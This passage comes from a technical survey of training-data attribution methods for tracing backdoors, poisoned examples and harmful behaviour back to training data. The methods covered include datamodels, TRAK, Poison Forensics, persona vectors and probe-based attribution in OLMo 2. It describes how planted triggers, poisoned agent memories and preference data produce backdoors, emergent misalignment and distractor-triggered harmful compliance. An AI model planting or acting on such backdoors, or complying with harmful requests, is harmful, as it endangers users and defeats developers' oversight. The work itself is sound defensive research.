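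Random variation between training runs can also hide a small effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) compared small networks trained with different single examples removed. Their outputs overlapped almost completely, and consistent differences appeared only in averages over a very large number of runs. A check in *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a fast way to estimate influence in language models, took 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 text sequences. Testing all 1,024 sequences in that small dataset the same way would take 51,250 runs.

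Adding up individual scores doesn't solve the group problem. In the illustration, the 100 scores of zero add up to zero, although removing all the copies would eliminate the backdoor. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs of examples:

change in behaviour ≈ sum of individual influences + ½ × δᵀH_f δ,

where δ is the combined shift in the parameters from removing the group, and H_f is the curvature of the behaviour being measured. Suppose a model has one parameter, H_f is 2, and removing either of two examples shifts the parameter by 0.1. The correction is 0.01 for each example alone but 0.04 for the pair, because it grows with the square of the shift.

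In six tests with small classifiers, this estimate matched the effects of removing groups and retraining much better than the plain sum did. But both of its terms are computed from the trained model. If the model has learned a backdoor so well that it responds to the trigger with near certainty, the gradient and curvature of that response may both be close to zero.

### Datamodels

Datamodels avoid this problem by removing a large part of the data at once. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, choose many random subsets of the training set, train a new network on each, and record its output on one test image. They then fit a linear formula that predicts this output from which training examples were present:

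predicted output = constant + sum of the weights of the examples present.

An example has a large positive weight if the output tends to be higher when the example is in the subset. The fit includes a penalty that sets most weights to zero, since a prediction probably depends on only a small part of the data.

Suppose each subset includes each of the 100 poisoned copies with a probability of one half. Whether the backdoor works depends on a given copy only when exactly 49 of the other 99 are present, which happens in about 8% of subsets. If the output is 1 when the backdoor works and 0 when it doesn't, each copy gets a weight of about 0.08, while irrelevant examples get zero. The poisoned copies therefore stand out, although leave-one-out retraining missed them.

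Subset size matters a great deal. If each subset instead includes each copy with a probability of three quarters, adding or removing a given copy changes the output in only about 3 subsets in 100 million. A linear formula can also fail on subsets very different from those used to fit it. Fitted to half-size subsets, it predicts an output of about 4.5 when all 100 copies are present, although the true maximum is 1.

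The linear formula was surprisingly accurate for real networks. On new random subsets of CIFAR-10, its predictions correlated with the networks' average outputs at above 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues also used the weights to choose which images to remove. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images was enough to make the network's answer wrong. Relabeling 35 images had the same effect.

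The drawback is that this method requires training many models. For half-size subsets alone, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10. At 17 seconds each, this takes about 59 days on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. The same networks can be reused for every test image, so investigating a second error requires only a new fit. But the method is impractical for large language models, which nobody could train hundreds of thousands of times.

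### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates datamodels with far fewer training runs. It treats a trained network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. It then estimates the effect of removing an example with a good formula that statisticians already had for logistic regression.

TRAK compresses these gradients with a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products between them. For each training example, it then calculates

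score = φ(test) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(example) × (1 − p),

where φ is a compressed gradient, Φ is the table of compressed gradients for the training set, and p is the probability the model gives to the example's recorded label. The matrix ΦᵀΦ does the job of the curvature in an influence function.

TRAK averages these quantities over several networks, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Using subsets helps when a poisoned example has duplicates. A network trained on all the data may fit the example almost perfectly, making 1 − p nearly zero, but a network trained on few or no copies of it is more likely to give it a lower probability.

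To test the scores, Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 random halves of each dataset. They added up the scores of the examples in each half and checked whether these sums correctly ranked the networks' outputs. TRAK did about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average, and influence functions did much worse.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines TRAK's approximations mathematically for models with fewer parameters than training examples. It concludes that treating the model as linear introduces substantial error but still lets TRAK separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy that separation.

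Datamodels and TRAK describe what a training procedure does on average, which *Position* (2026) distinguishes from how each example affected one particular model. Data used late in training has more influence on a model, and averaging over runs with different data orders hides this. These methods may therefore be less accurate about a specific deployed model than about similar models in general.

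### Averaging over subsets of different sizes

Lin and colleagues use subsets of many sizes because an investigator doesn't know in advance which size will reveal the poison. Their average marginal effect (AME) is the average change in a behaviour from adding an example to a random subset of the other data. For each subset, they draw a probability from a list and include each example with that probability. They then train a model on every subset and use a linear fit, similar to that of datamodels, to estimate all the effects at once.

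The AME is closely related to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the participants who produced it. If p is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the two are equal. In the illustration, each poisoned copy has a Shapley value of 1/100, and the 100 values add up to 1, the full effect of the backdoor. Calculating the Shapley values of N examples exactly requires training up to about 2ᴺ models.

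Lin and colleagues prove that estimating the AME takes on the order of k log N models if only k of the N examples matter, so doubling the dataset adds relatively few models. In their experiments they trained c × k × log₂N models, with c between 8 and 48. For 50 poisoned images among 50,000 and c = 16, this comes to about 12,500 models.

To limit false accusations, they give each example a dummy counterpart that is present or absent at random but plays no part in training. They accuse an example only if its estimated effect is sufficiently larger than its counterpart's. With the 12,500 models, 96.9% of the accused images were poisoned, but the method found only 54.4% of the poisoned images. Fine-tuning an existing network on each subset, which took less computation than training from scratch, allowed about 18,700 models and raised the share found to 87.1%.

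The AME can also distinguish between attacks. When the researchers planted three backdoors with 20 images each, the method mostly picked out the images behind the error under investigation. A screening method they tested for comparison grouped nearly all the poisoned images together, along with many clean ones.

Finding the responsible examples in a language model's training data would take many more runs. For 250 bad documents among 100 million, k log₂N is about 6,600, so with c between 8 and 24, the search would take roughly 53,000 to 160,000 pretraining runs. If all 250 came from one of 10,000 websites and the investigator included or excluded whole websites, k would be 1 and the total would fall to about 110–320. These figures are rough because c comes from much smaller experiments, but they show why it is useful to record where data came from.

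Lin and colleagues tested such grouping on product reviews by dividing 300,000 users into 300 groups. With 1,500 models, they found 60% of the poisoned users and wrongly flagged almost no others. They found none when they used the same number of models without grouping.

### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

The AME starts from an observed error. By contrast, in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use datamodels to look for backdoors before anyone has noticed one. They argue that backdoors cannot be detected without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger can be indistinguishable from a natural feature.

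In one demonstration, researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels correct. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when they had hats. A detector can't tell from the dataset alone whether an attacker added the hats or whether cats in hats are just common. Some datasets contain a backdoor that nobody planted. For example, adding a small tennis ball to an image can make a network trained on the original ImageNet classify the whole image as a tennis ball.

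Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average output on images with some feature when k other images with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength at k is

g(k + 1) − g(k),

or the gain from one more such image. An effective backdoor must be strong at some k, because the trigger does little without poisoned images and a lot with all of them.

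The researchers first train 100,000 networks on random subsets of the training images and fit a datamodel for each image. Each datamodel shows which other images help the network give that image its recorded label. Images with the same trigger help one another, so the researchers search for a group whose members have higher weights in one another's datamodels than images outside the group have. Because finding the best group exactly would take too long, they start from random groups and swap images in and out while this improves the result. They repeat this search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, and give a high score to images that often end up in the final groups.

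They tested this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, removing the top-scoring 10% of images (20% in one case) and retraining. The table gives the retrained network's accuracy on test images with the trigger. Inverse self-paced learning is a defence that assumes poisoned images don't help the model classify clean ones.

| Defence | Four attacks with wrong labels | Four attacks with correct labels |
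|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7–49.6 | 41.9–75.6 |
| Activation clustering | 10.8–48.9 | 51.1–82.8 |
| Spectral signatures | 13.3–78.2 | 71.9–85.6 |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 85.2–86.2 | 71.3–86.1 |
| Datamodel search | 83.1–85.1 | 83.7–84.8 |

The datamodel search was the most consistent, although inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of the eight cases. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points. When 1.5% of the dataset is poisoned, at least 85% of the images the method removes are clean.

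The assumption initially failed in one of the eight cases, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Random halves of the dataset contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was almost zero. Using subsets with 30% of the data solved the problem. The researchers diagnosed it by looking at the poisoned images. A real investigator couldn't do that and would have to try several subset sizes.

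A natural feature could also be stronger than the backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would itself make a better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to ignore it. This is a reasonable answer if the goal is a robust model, but it means that someone looking for an attacker cannot treat a high score as proof of malice.

### Poison Forensics

An observed error makes the search much easier, because the investigator can check whether removing a group weakens that error. Poison Forensics, the tracing method of Shan and colleagues, uses this check as follows:

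1. For each training example, calculate the gradient that would push the model towards giving every class an equal probability. This approximates how the model's last layer would change if it had learned nothing from the example.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Make the model approximately unlearn one cluster. Fine-tuning pushes its answers on that cluster towards equal probabilities while preserving its answers on the rest of the data.
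4. Check the loss on the original error, using the attacker's label. If the loss hasn't risen, the error didn't depend on that cluster, so mark it as innocent and set it aside.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no more clusters can be set aside. The examples left over are the suspects.

The check needs only a yes-or-no result, so the method never estimates how much any single example contributed. In a test with a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, the loss on the attacker's input was 0.09 before any unlearning (a probability of about 91% for the attacker's label). Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (a probability of 98%), while unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1%).

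Shan and colleagues tested Poison Forensics against six attacks on image and malware classifiers, some of them on two datasets, and traced 1,000 errors for each pairing of attack and dataset. Its precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) was at least 98.4%, and its recall (the share of poisoned examples that it flagged) was at least 96.8%. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures for the CIFAR-10 backdoor, and on ImageNet they had not finished after 15 days on four processors. Poison Forensics took between 2 minutes and about 3.5 hours on one processor.

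The researchers also adapted screening methods to the same task. The table gives precision and recall as percentages. Deep k-NN looks for anomalies in the model's activations.

| Attack | Adapted screening method | Its precision / recall | Poison Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | Spectral signatures | 95.3 / 92.4 | 99.5 / 98.9 |
| Eyeglasses as a trigger, face recognition | Spectral signatures | 43.2 / 67.4 | 99.5 / 97.1 |
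| Clean-label backdoor, malware detection | Spectral signatures | 2.1 / 15.1 | 99.2 / 98.2 |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | Deep k-NN | 49.3 / 53.9 | 99.7 / 96.8 |

The poisoned examples that Poison Forensics missed seem to have had little effect. In the eyeglasses attack, leaving out only the missed images reduced the attack's success rate by 0.08%, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned images reduced it by 1.02%.

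The method still depends on grouping the poisoned examples together. If 40 of the 100 copies in the earlier illustration landed in one cluster, unlearning them would leave 60, which would be enough for the backdoor to work, and the method would wrongly mark those 40 as clean. Shan and colleagues tested attackers who tried to split their poison across clusters, but examples with the same trigger and purpose stayed close together. In the face-recognition attack they report in detail, precision and recall remained above 96%. Attackers who tried to make their poison resemble clean data mostly weakened their own attacks.

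These results are strong, but most of the backdoor tests used datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. The results don't show that the clusters would separate a few hundred poisoned documents from hundreds of millions of clean ones.

### Tracing in language models

Later researchers have taken traceback beyond ordinary classifiers. *UTrace* (2024) addresses collaborative training, in which several parties build a model without sharing their private data. Other systems trace a language model's answer back to text in its context. *TracLLM* (2025) does this for long prompts and for the stored memories of AI agents, and *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) looks for the exact poisoned passage in retrieved documents. In one *TracLLM* test, an agent had 50 memories, three of them malicious. Removing the five that the method identified cut the attack's success rate from 91% to zero. Tracing an answer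 to text in the context is much easier than tracing it to training data, because the investigator can delete a text and run the model again without retraining it.

Most of the recent work on training data concerns fine-tuning. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts from one prompt that produces a harmful answer and looks for the responsible examples using gradients of the model's internal representations. It reports nearly 100% precision in finding harmful examples that the researchers had mixed into the data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) traces malicious code suggestions to the files used in fine-tuning. It compares its method with Poison Forensics and with giving another language model the candidate files and asking which are responsible.

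Emergent misalignment is a harder test because the training examples and the harmful answers are about different subjects. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied two models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of each model's own misaligned answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in the Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in the Qwen model, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

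Their method is fast because it simplifies *LoRIF* and calculates gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. Using a small model, they processed all 939,343 examples of a popular fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight H100 processors. Reddy and colleagues say the computation needed to calculate a gradient for every example has held back tracing methods such as Poison Forensics. They suggest combining those methods with their faster way of calculating gradients but leave this to future work.

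Repeated examples remain a problem for attribution even when gradients take little compute. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned language models on invented facts, so the researchers knew exactly which documents had taught each one. It found that attribution consistently got worse when several documents contained the same fact, or when other documents used similar words. The evidence for a fact was usually concentrated in a small part of a document, so averaging scores over the whole text diluted it.

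Developers could avoid some of this work by preparing for it during training. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to name the data source behind its behaviour. The developer can then make the model refuse requests that draw on a bad source, without retraining it. Developers must label the sources before training, so the method can't help with existing models. It also identifies sources rather than individual examples.

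## Finding the responsible examples through the model's internal activations

Gradient methods run each training example forwards through the model, then backwards to see how the parameters would change. An investigator can avoid the backward pass by comparing the model's activations instead. The investigator finds a direction in activation space that corresponds to the unwanted behaviour, then ranks the training examples by how strongly their activations point along it.

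### A behaviour as a direction

The approach relies on the empirical finding that many high-level behaviours correspond roughly to directions in activation space. Wang and colleagues used the same finding to make GPT-4o misaligned by adding a single component to its activations. Investigators usually average one layer's activations over all the tokens of a text.

One way to find the direction is to train a probe on texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had a language model write strong examples of both kinds and fitted a logistic regression to their activations. They then gave each training document x the score

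s(x) = ŵ · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the document's mean activation, μ is the average of h over all the training documents, and ŵ is the list of probe weights scaled to length 1. The score measures how far the document lies from the average along the probe's direction.

Because preference training contrasts two answers to each prompt, Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compare differences. For a prompt that the model answers differently after training, they subtract the activations for the old answer from those for the new one, which gives a behaviour vector b. For each preference pair, they subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one, which gives a vector d. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

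score = (b · d)/(‖b‖ ‖d‖).

A positive score means that the pair pushes the model in the direction in which its behaviour changed.

Suppose a model has only two activations, one that rises when an answer complies with a harmful request and one that rises with the answer's length. The model used to refuse a request, with activations (1, 2), but now complies at greater length, with activations (5, 5). The behaviour vector is the difference, (4, 3), which has magnitude 5. The table compares this vector with three preference pairs. The last column gives the distance along the vector's direction, which a probe with ŵ = (0.8, 0.6) would measure.

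| Preference pair | Accepted minus rejected | Cosine | Distance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accepted answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses | (5, 0) | 0.8 | 4 |
| The same pair with the labels swapped | (−5, 0) | −0.8 | −4 |
| Both answers are harmless, but the accepted one is much longer | (0, 10) | 0.6 | 6 |

Distance ranks the harmless pair first because its answers differ so much in length. The cosine ranks the harmful pair first but still gives the harmless one 0.6, because the behaviour vector mixes compliance with length. If the investigator had used answers of equal length to build the vector, the vector would be (4, 0) and the harmless pair would score zero.

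### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It automatically collects activations with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between the two averages.

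A developer can use a persona vector v to screen training data by calculating the projection difference,

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where a stands for the mean activations, y is the training answer to prompt x, and y′ is the answer the model already gives. Subtracting y′ matters because a model learns little from answers like its own. If a training answer lies at 6 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer lies at 5.5, the example scores only 0.5.

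The calculation uses only the original model, so a developer can do it before training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says it catches problems that content filters miss. Xiao and Aranguri note that the projections correlated strongly with how models changed after training. However, the developer must decide in advance which traits to check.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Most tests of attribution use bad examples that researchers added themselves. Xiao and Aranguri instead studied a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can change the data and repeat a stage of training.

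After supervised fine-tuning, Ai2 trained OLMo 2 with DPO on 378,341 automatically generated preference pairs. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and a random choice from the rest became the rejected one.

The resulting model still refused plain harmful requests, but it complied with some when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri call this distractor-triggered compliance. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter version never agreed to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the prompt also asked for no more than 50 words.

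That was an extreme case. Xiao and Aranguri collected 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a distractor, and sampled 100 answers to each. The model gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time, while the checkpoint from before DPO almost never did. The 32-billion-parameter version gave them 25% of the time. GPT-5-mini judged the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 90.6% of a sample of 500. Standard safety tests would miss the problem because they present harmful requests without distractors.

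To build a behaviour vector, the researchers generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that produced harmful answers only after DPO and only with a distractor. For each one, they took a harmful answer from the DPO model and a harmless answer from the earlier checkpoint. They ran both answers through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the activations at layer 20. The behaviour vector is the average of the 150 differences. (They call it a probe, although it is an average and not a trained classifier.)

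Before using the vector to rank data, the researchers checked that it captured the behaviour. Adding twice the vector to the earlier checkpoint's activations raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% on prompts with a distractor but had little effect on prompts without one, which suggests that the vector represents something more specific than general harmfulness.

The highest-scoring preference pairs mostly had harmful prompts, often with detailed instructions about tone or format, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer was the refusal. One of the top five prompts asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the bottom one asked for exaggerated insults. Training on the dataset therefore taught the model to comply with some requests and refuse very similar ones.

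### Retraining OLMo 2 on changed data

Xiao and Aranguri removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint. In other runs, they kept these pairs but swapped the accepted and rejected answers. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen pairs and with the top pairs from two other rankings. One ranking used LESS, a gradient method adapted to the Adam optimiser, and the other used GPT-5-mini's ratings of how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one.

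The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on the 120 test prompts after each change. Without any change, it was 7.63%.

| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
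| Activation differences | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

With 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, the activation method did best. Removing those pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their labels instead gave a 78% reduction. But when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, LESS and the toxicity judge both did better, so an investigator who wants a short list to read might prefer one of those.

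The 78% reduction overstates what the ranking contributed, because swapping 30,000 random pairs already reduced harmful answers by 35%. Random removal gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, so chance differences between training runs may explain gaps of about a percentage point. The published confidence intervals cover only variation between prompts.

LESS did worse with 30,000 pairs removed than with 12,000, even though the larger set included the smaller one. Xiao and Aranguri hypothesise that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for examples unlike the target behaviour. They suggest that similarity in activations reflects meaning and stays stable further down the ranking.

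Removing pairs had no clear effect on the model's mathematics or its ability to follow instructions. Swapping 30,000 pairs lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to 68–70% under every ranking. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Ranking the whole dataset took 12 hours on an H100 processor and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours ($320), and the toxicity judge cost $500. These figures exclude the cost of building the behaviour vector. Finding the 150 prompts for it meant sampling 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without a distractor, from each of two checkpoints, then having GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million answers. LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity judge didn't need them.

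The ranking also helped identify which of the 20 source models had supplied the bad answers. Xiao and Aranguri calculated the share of each model's accepted answers that appeared in the top 3,000 pairs. They then removed every pair containing an answer from the four models with the highest shares, which reduced harmful answers to 2.33%. A variant of the method compares each pair with all 150 differences separately and keeps the highest cosine. It identified a slightly different set of four models, and removing their data gave the lowest rate of all, 1.17%.

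This is a drastic change, since those four models wrote the accepted answers in about a quarter of the dataset. The toxicity judge selected four other models, and removing their data also reduced the rate, to 3.03%. Removing the data of four randomly chosen models would show how much the choice matters.

### Finding behaviours without a target

The same vectors can help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. Xiao and Aranguri randomly sampled user prompts and preference pairs, then calculated the cosine similarity between every prompt's behaviour vector and every pair's vector. An algorithm grouped prompts that matched similar pairs, and pairs that matched similar prompts. A person still had to read each group and work out what its members had in common.

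One group showed that DPO had taught the model to put section titles in bold, and another showed that the model now gave longer replies to greetings. Separate tests confirmed both changes. The average number of bold markers per answer rose from 1.1 to 6.1, and replies to greetings grew from about 20 to 34 tokens. A third group contained harmful prompts that the earlier checkpoint refused and the DPO model answered. Similar groups appeared in other random samples.

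In OLMo 3, the next generation, the clustering pointed to harmful role-play. On that group's prompts, DPO had raised the rate of harmful answers from 39.3% to 70.0%. The increase for role-play in general may be smaller, because the researchers measured this one on the same prompts they had used to find the problem.

Xiao and Aranguri present distractor-triggered compliance as a behaviour revealed by clustering. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri is a researcher, describes the same work more cautiously in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. It says that the researchers first noticed the behaviour in a collection of real user prompts, and it doesn't claim that clustering alone would find it again.

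Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire's researchers have since tried to predict such changes before a full training run, using Olmo 3's preference data. They traced part of an increase in harmful compliance to individual preference pairs that rewarded it. They also found that preference training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change few people would have thought to test for.

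### Concept Influence

Comparing activations takes little compute, but it ignores how a training step on one example changes the model's response to another. Influence functions do estimate this, but they usually measure the effect on one particular answer, so they tend to favour training examples that share words with it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep the influence function and change what it measures. Their behaviour is v · a(x), or how strongly the activations on a test input x point along the vector for a concept such as "evil". The influence of a training example z is then

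−∇(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

The rest of the calculation, including the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature H, works as before. (Kowal and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign, which would reverse the ranking if taken literally.)

They also show that the faster activation scores are simplified versions of this formula:

1. Ignore the curvature. The score becomes −vᵀJ_x J_zᵀg, where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. J_x and J_z are matrices that record how much each activation changes when each parameter changes, for the test input and the training example.
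2. Replace J_x J_zᵀ with the identity matrix, which leaves −v · g.
3. The direction −g is the change in activations that would make the training answer more likely. Approximate it by the activations for the training answer minus those for the model's own answer. The result is the projection difference used with persona vectors.
4. Leave out the model's own answer. The score is now v · a(x, y), which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter.

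The second step makes the strongest assumption, which is that a change to the activations for the training example carries over exactly to the test input, however different the two texts are. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* also uses gradients in activation space, and applies them to backdoors and contaminated knowledge as well as harmful content.

On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds. The projection difference took 142 seconds, mainly because the model had to write its own answers. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence functions took 1,161. The vector filter was 20.4 times as fast as ordinary influence functions and the projection difference was 8.2 times as fast, even without counting the time influence functions need to compute the curvature.

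Kowal and colleagues compared accuracy on four datasets, each with equal numbers of benign and bad examples. The bad examples were extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or wrong answers to school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned two small chat models on each dataset, ranked the examples, and retrained after removing either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked ones. Another language model scored the models' answers for "evil" or sycophancy.

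Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The harm was concentrated in relatively few examples. One model had an "evil" score of about 1% when trained on the full insecure-code dataset, and about 10% when Kowal and colleagues trained it on a small subset with high influence instead. Some of that increase probably came from leaving out the benign half of the data.

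The simple scores did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with the opinions and medical advice, but much worse when it didn't. On the mathematics dataset, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the bad examples. An arithmetic mistake has little in common with an evil answer, even if training on many of them makes a model slightly more evil. The projection difference was less affected, and for sycophancy in one of the models it was the best method on the opinions and medical datasets.

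In one test, a misaligned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Kowal and colleagues used components from a sparse autoencoder to group the training data by subject. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Concept Influence gave higher scores to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, whose influence came mostly from the bad examples.

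The fast methods also worked on real data. OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and about 2–3% of them are toxic. Training a base model on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The differences in "evil" score are small, and some of the improvement may come from training on less data, since the score generally rose with the amount of data.

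A smaller experiment started without a named concept. The researchers planted a backdoor in a model with 33 million parameters and looked for internal features that appeared only after the backdoor training. They used those features to rank training examples without knowing the trigger, and the ranking scored 0.946 on a measure where 1 is perfect. However, they needed the original model and clean data to isolate the features, which an investigator may not have.

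### Separating the harmful part of a text

An investigator can also start from a few known unsafe texts and look for training examples with similar activations. But most of an unsafe text is ordinary language, so averaging the activations over all its tokens obscures the signal. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, distinguishes the critical tokens that make a text unsafe from neutral ones, such as "the" or the words of a harmless fact.

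Suppose again that there are two activations, one for danger and one for cooking. An unsafe text has two critical tokens at (5, 0) and eight neutral tokens about cooking at (0, 5), so its mean is (1, 4). A harmless recipe at (0, 5) has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this mean. Another unsafe text, with the same critical tokens but nothing about cooking, has a mean of (1, 0) and a cosine similarity of 0.24. If the investigator instead compares both texts with only the critical tokens of the first text, the recipe scores 0 and the second unsafe text scores 1.

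The method, Denoised Representation Attribution, reduces the influence of neutral tokens in both the known unsafe texts and the training data. In tests on finding jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and gender bias, it significantly improved attribution and outperformed the leading detectors, most of which were moderation classifiers. An earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025), notes that such classifiers also take a lot of compute to train. Attribution from examples doesn't require this training and isn't limited to fixed categories, but someone must first find the examples. A token that is harmless elsewhere can also make a text dangerous.

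### Similarity and cause

Rosser and Lee compared several methods on data where they knew which examples were bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. Their activation method scored each document by comparing how the model's activations on it changed during fine-tuning with the average change on test questions.

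| Method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation changes | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The judge did best, as expected when a reader can easily see the fault. The activation method found fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but reduced misalignment more, perhaps because the examples it found were more harmful. Counting the bad examples a method finds is therefore an imperfect substitute for retraining.

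An activation score can identify the wrong examples if the model doesn't represent the behaviour as a single direction, or if the investigator's direction also captures something else, such as length. Even with a good direction, an example can resemble a behaviour without causing it. A novel with a convincing villain might score highly for "evil" even though the model learned nothing new from it.

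An example can also help cause a behaviour without resembling it. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, the clean lists of numbers that brought out the backdoor came from a model without the trait, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to get high activation scores.

Scoring examples separately can give every copy of a poisoned example a high score, whereas leave-one-out retraining can miss them all. But because each score ignores the other examples, it can't show whether removing an example would change the model's behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri had to retrain OLMo 2 to find out, and they tested only one behaviour in one family of models. For most of the broader behaviours that Rosser and Lee studied, removing the examples their probes ranked highest worked no better than removing random ones.

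## Whether removing the identified examples removes the behaviour

Ranking training examples by their influence on a behaviour implies that the behaviour will weaken if the model trains without the top ones. To check this with the retraining test, researchers remove the highest-ranked examples, train again from the same starting point with the same settings, and measure the behaviour. They then compare the result with that of removing the same number of random examples.

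### Random removal and repeated runs

Removing any data changes a model, because training gets shorter and some of the bad examples are removed by chance. In Rosser and Lee's financial-advice test, removing the half of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment by about a third. But removing a random half reduced it by about a quarter, so most of the improvement did not depend on the ranking.

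Two training runs on identical data also produce different models, because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared this noise with the effect of the data. It divided the variance in a model's output across runs on the same data by the variance caused by training on different random subsets. The median ratio was 0.19 for a language model fine-tuned on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 it was 3.43, so chance caused more than three times as much variance as the choice of training examples. With only one run per dataset, chance can make a ranking look much better or worse than it is. Researchers therefore repeat each run with several seeds, which are numbers that fix the random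 choices.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues used to evaluate TRAK, tests the whole ranking, while removing the top-ranked examples tests only one end of it. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and retrain the model on each. They predict each retrained model's output on one test input by summing the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The score is the Spearman correlation between predictions and outputs, which compares only their order. A score of 1 means that the predictions put the outputs in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they are no better than chance. Researchers average the score over many test inputs.

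Suppose a method gives four training examples, A to D, scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0.

| Subset | Predicted output | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.7 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.8 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.2 |

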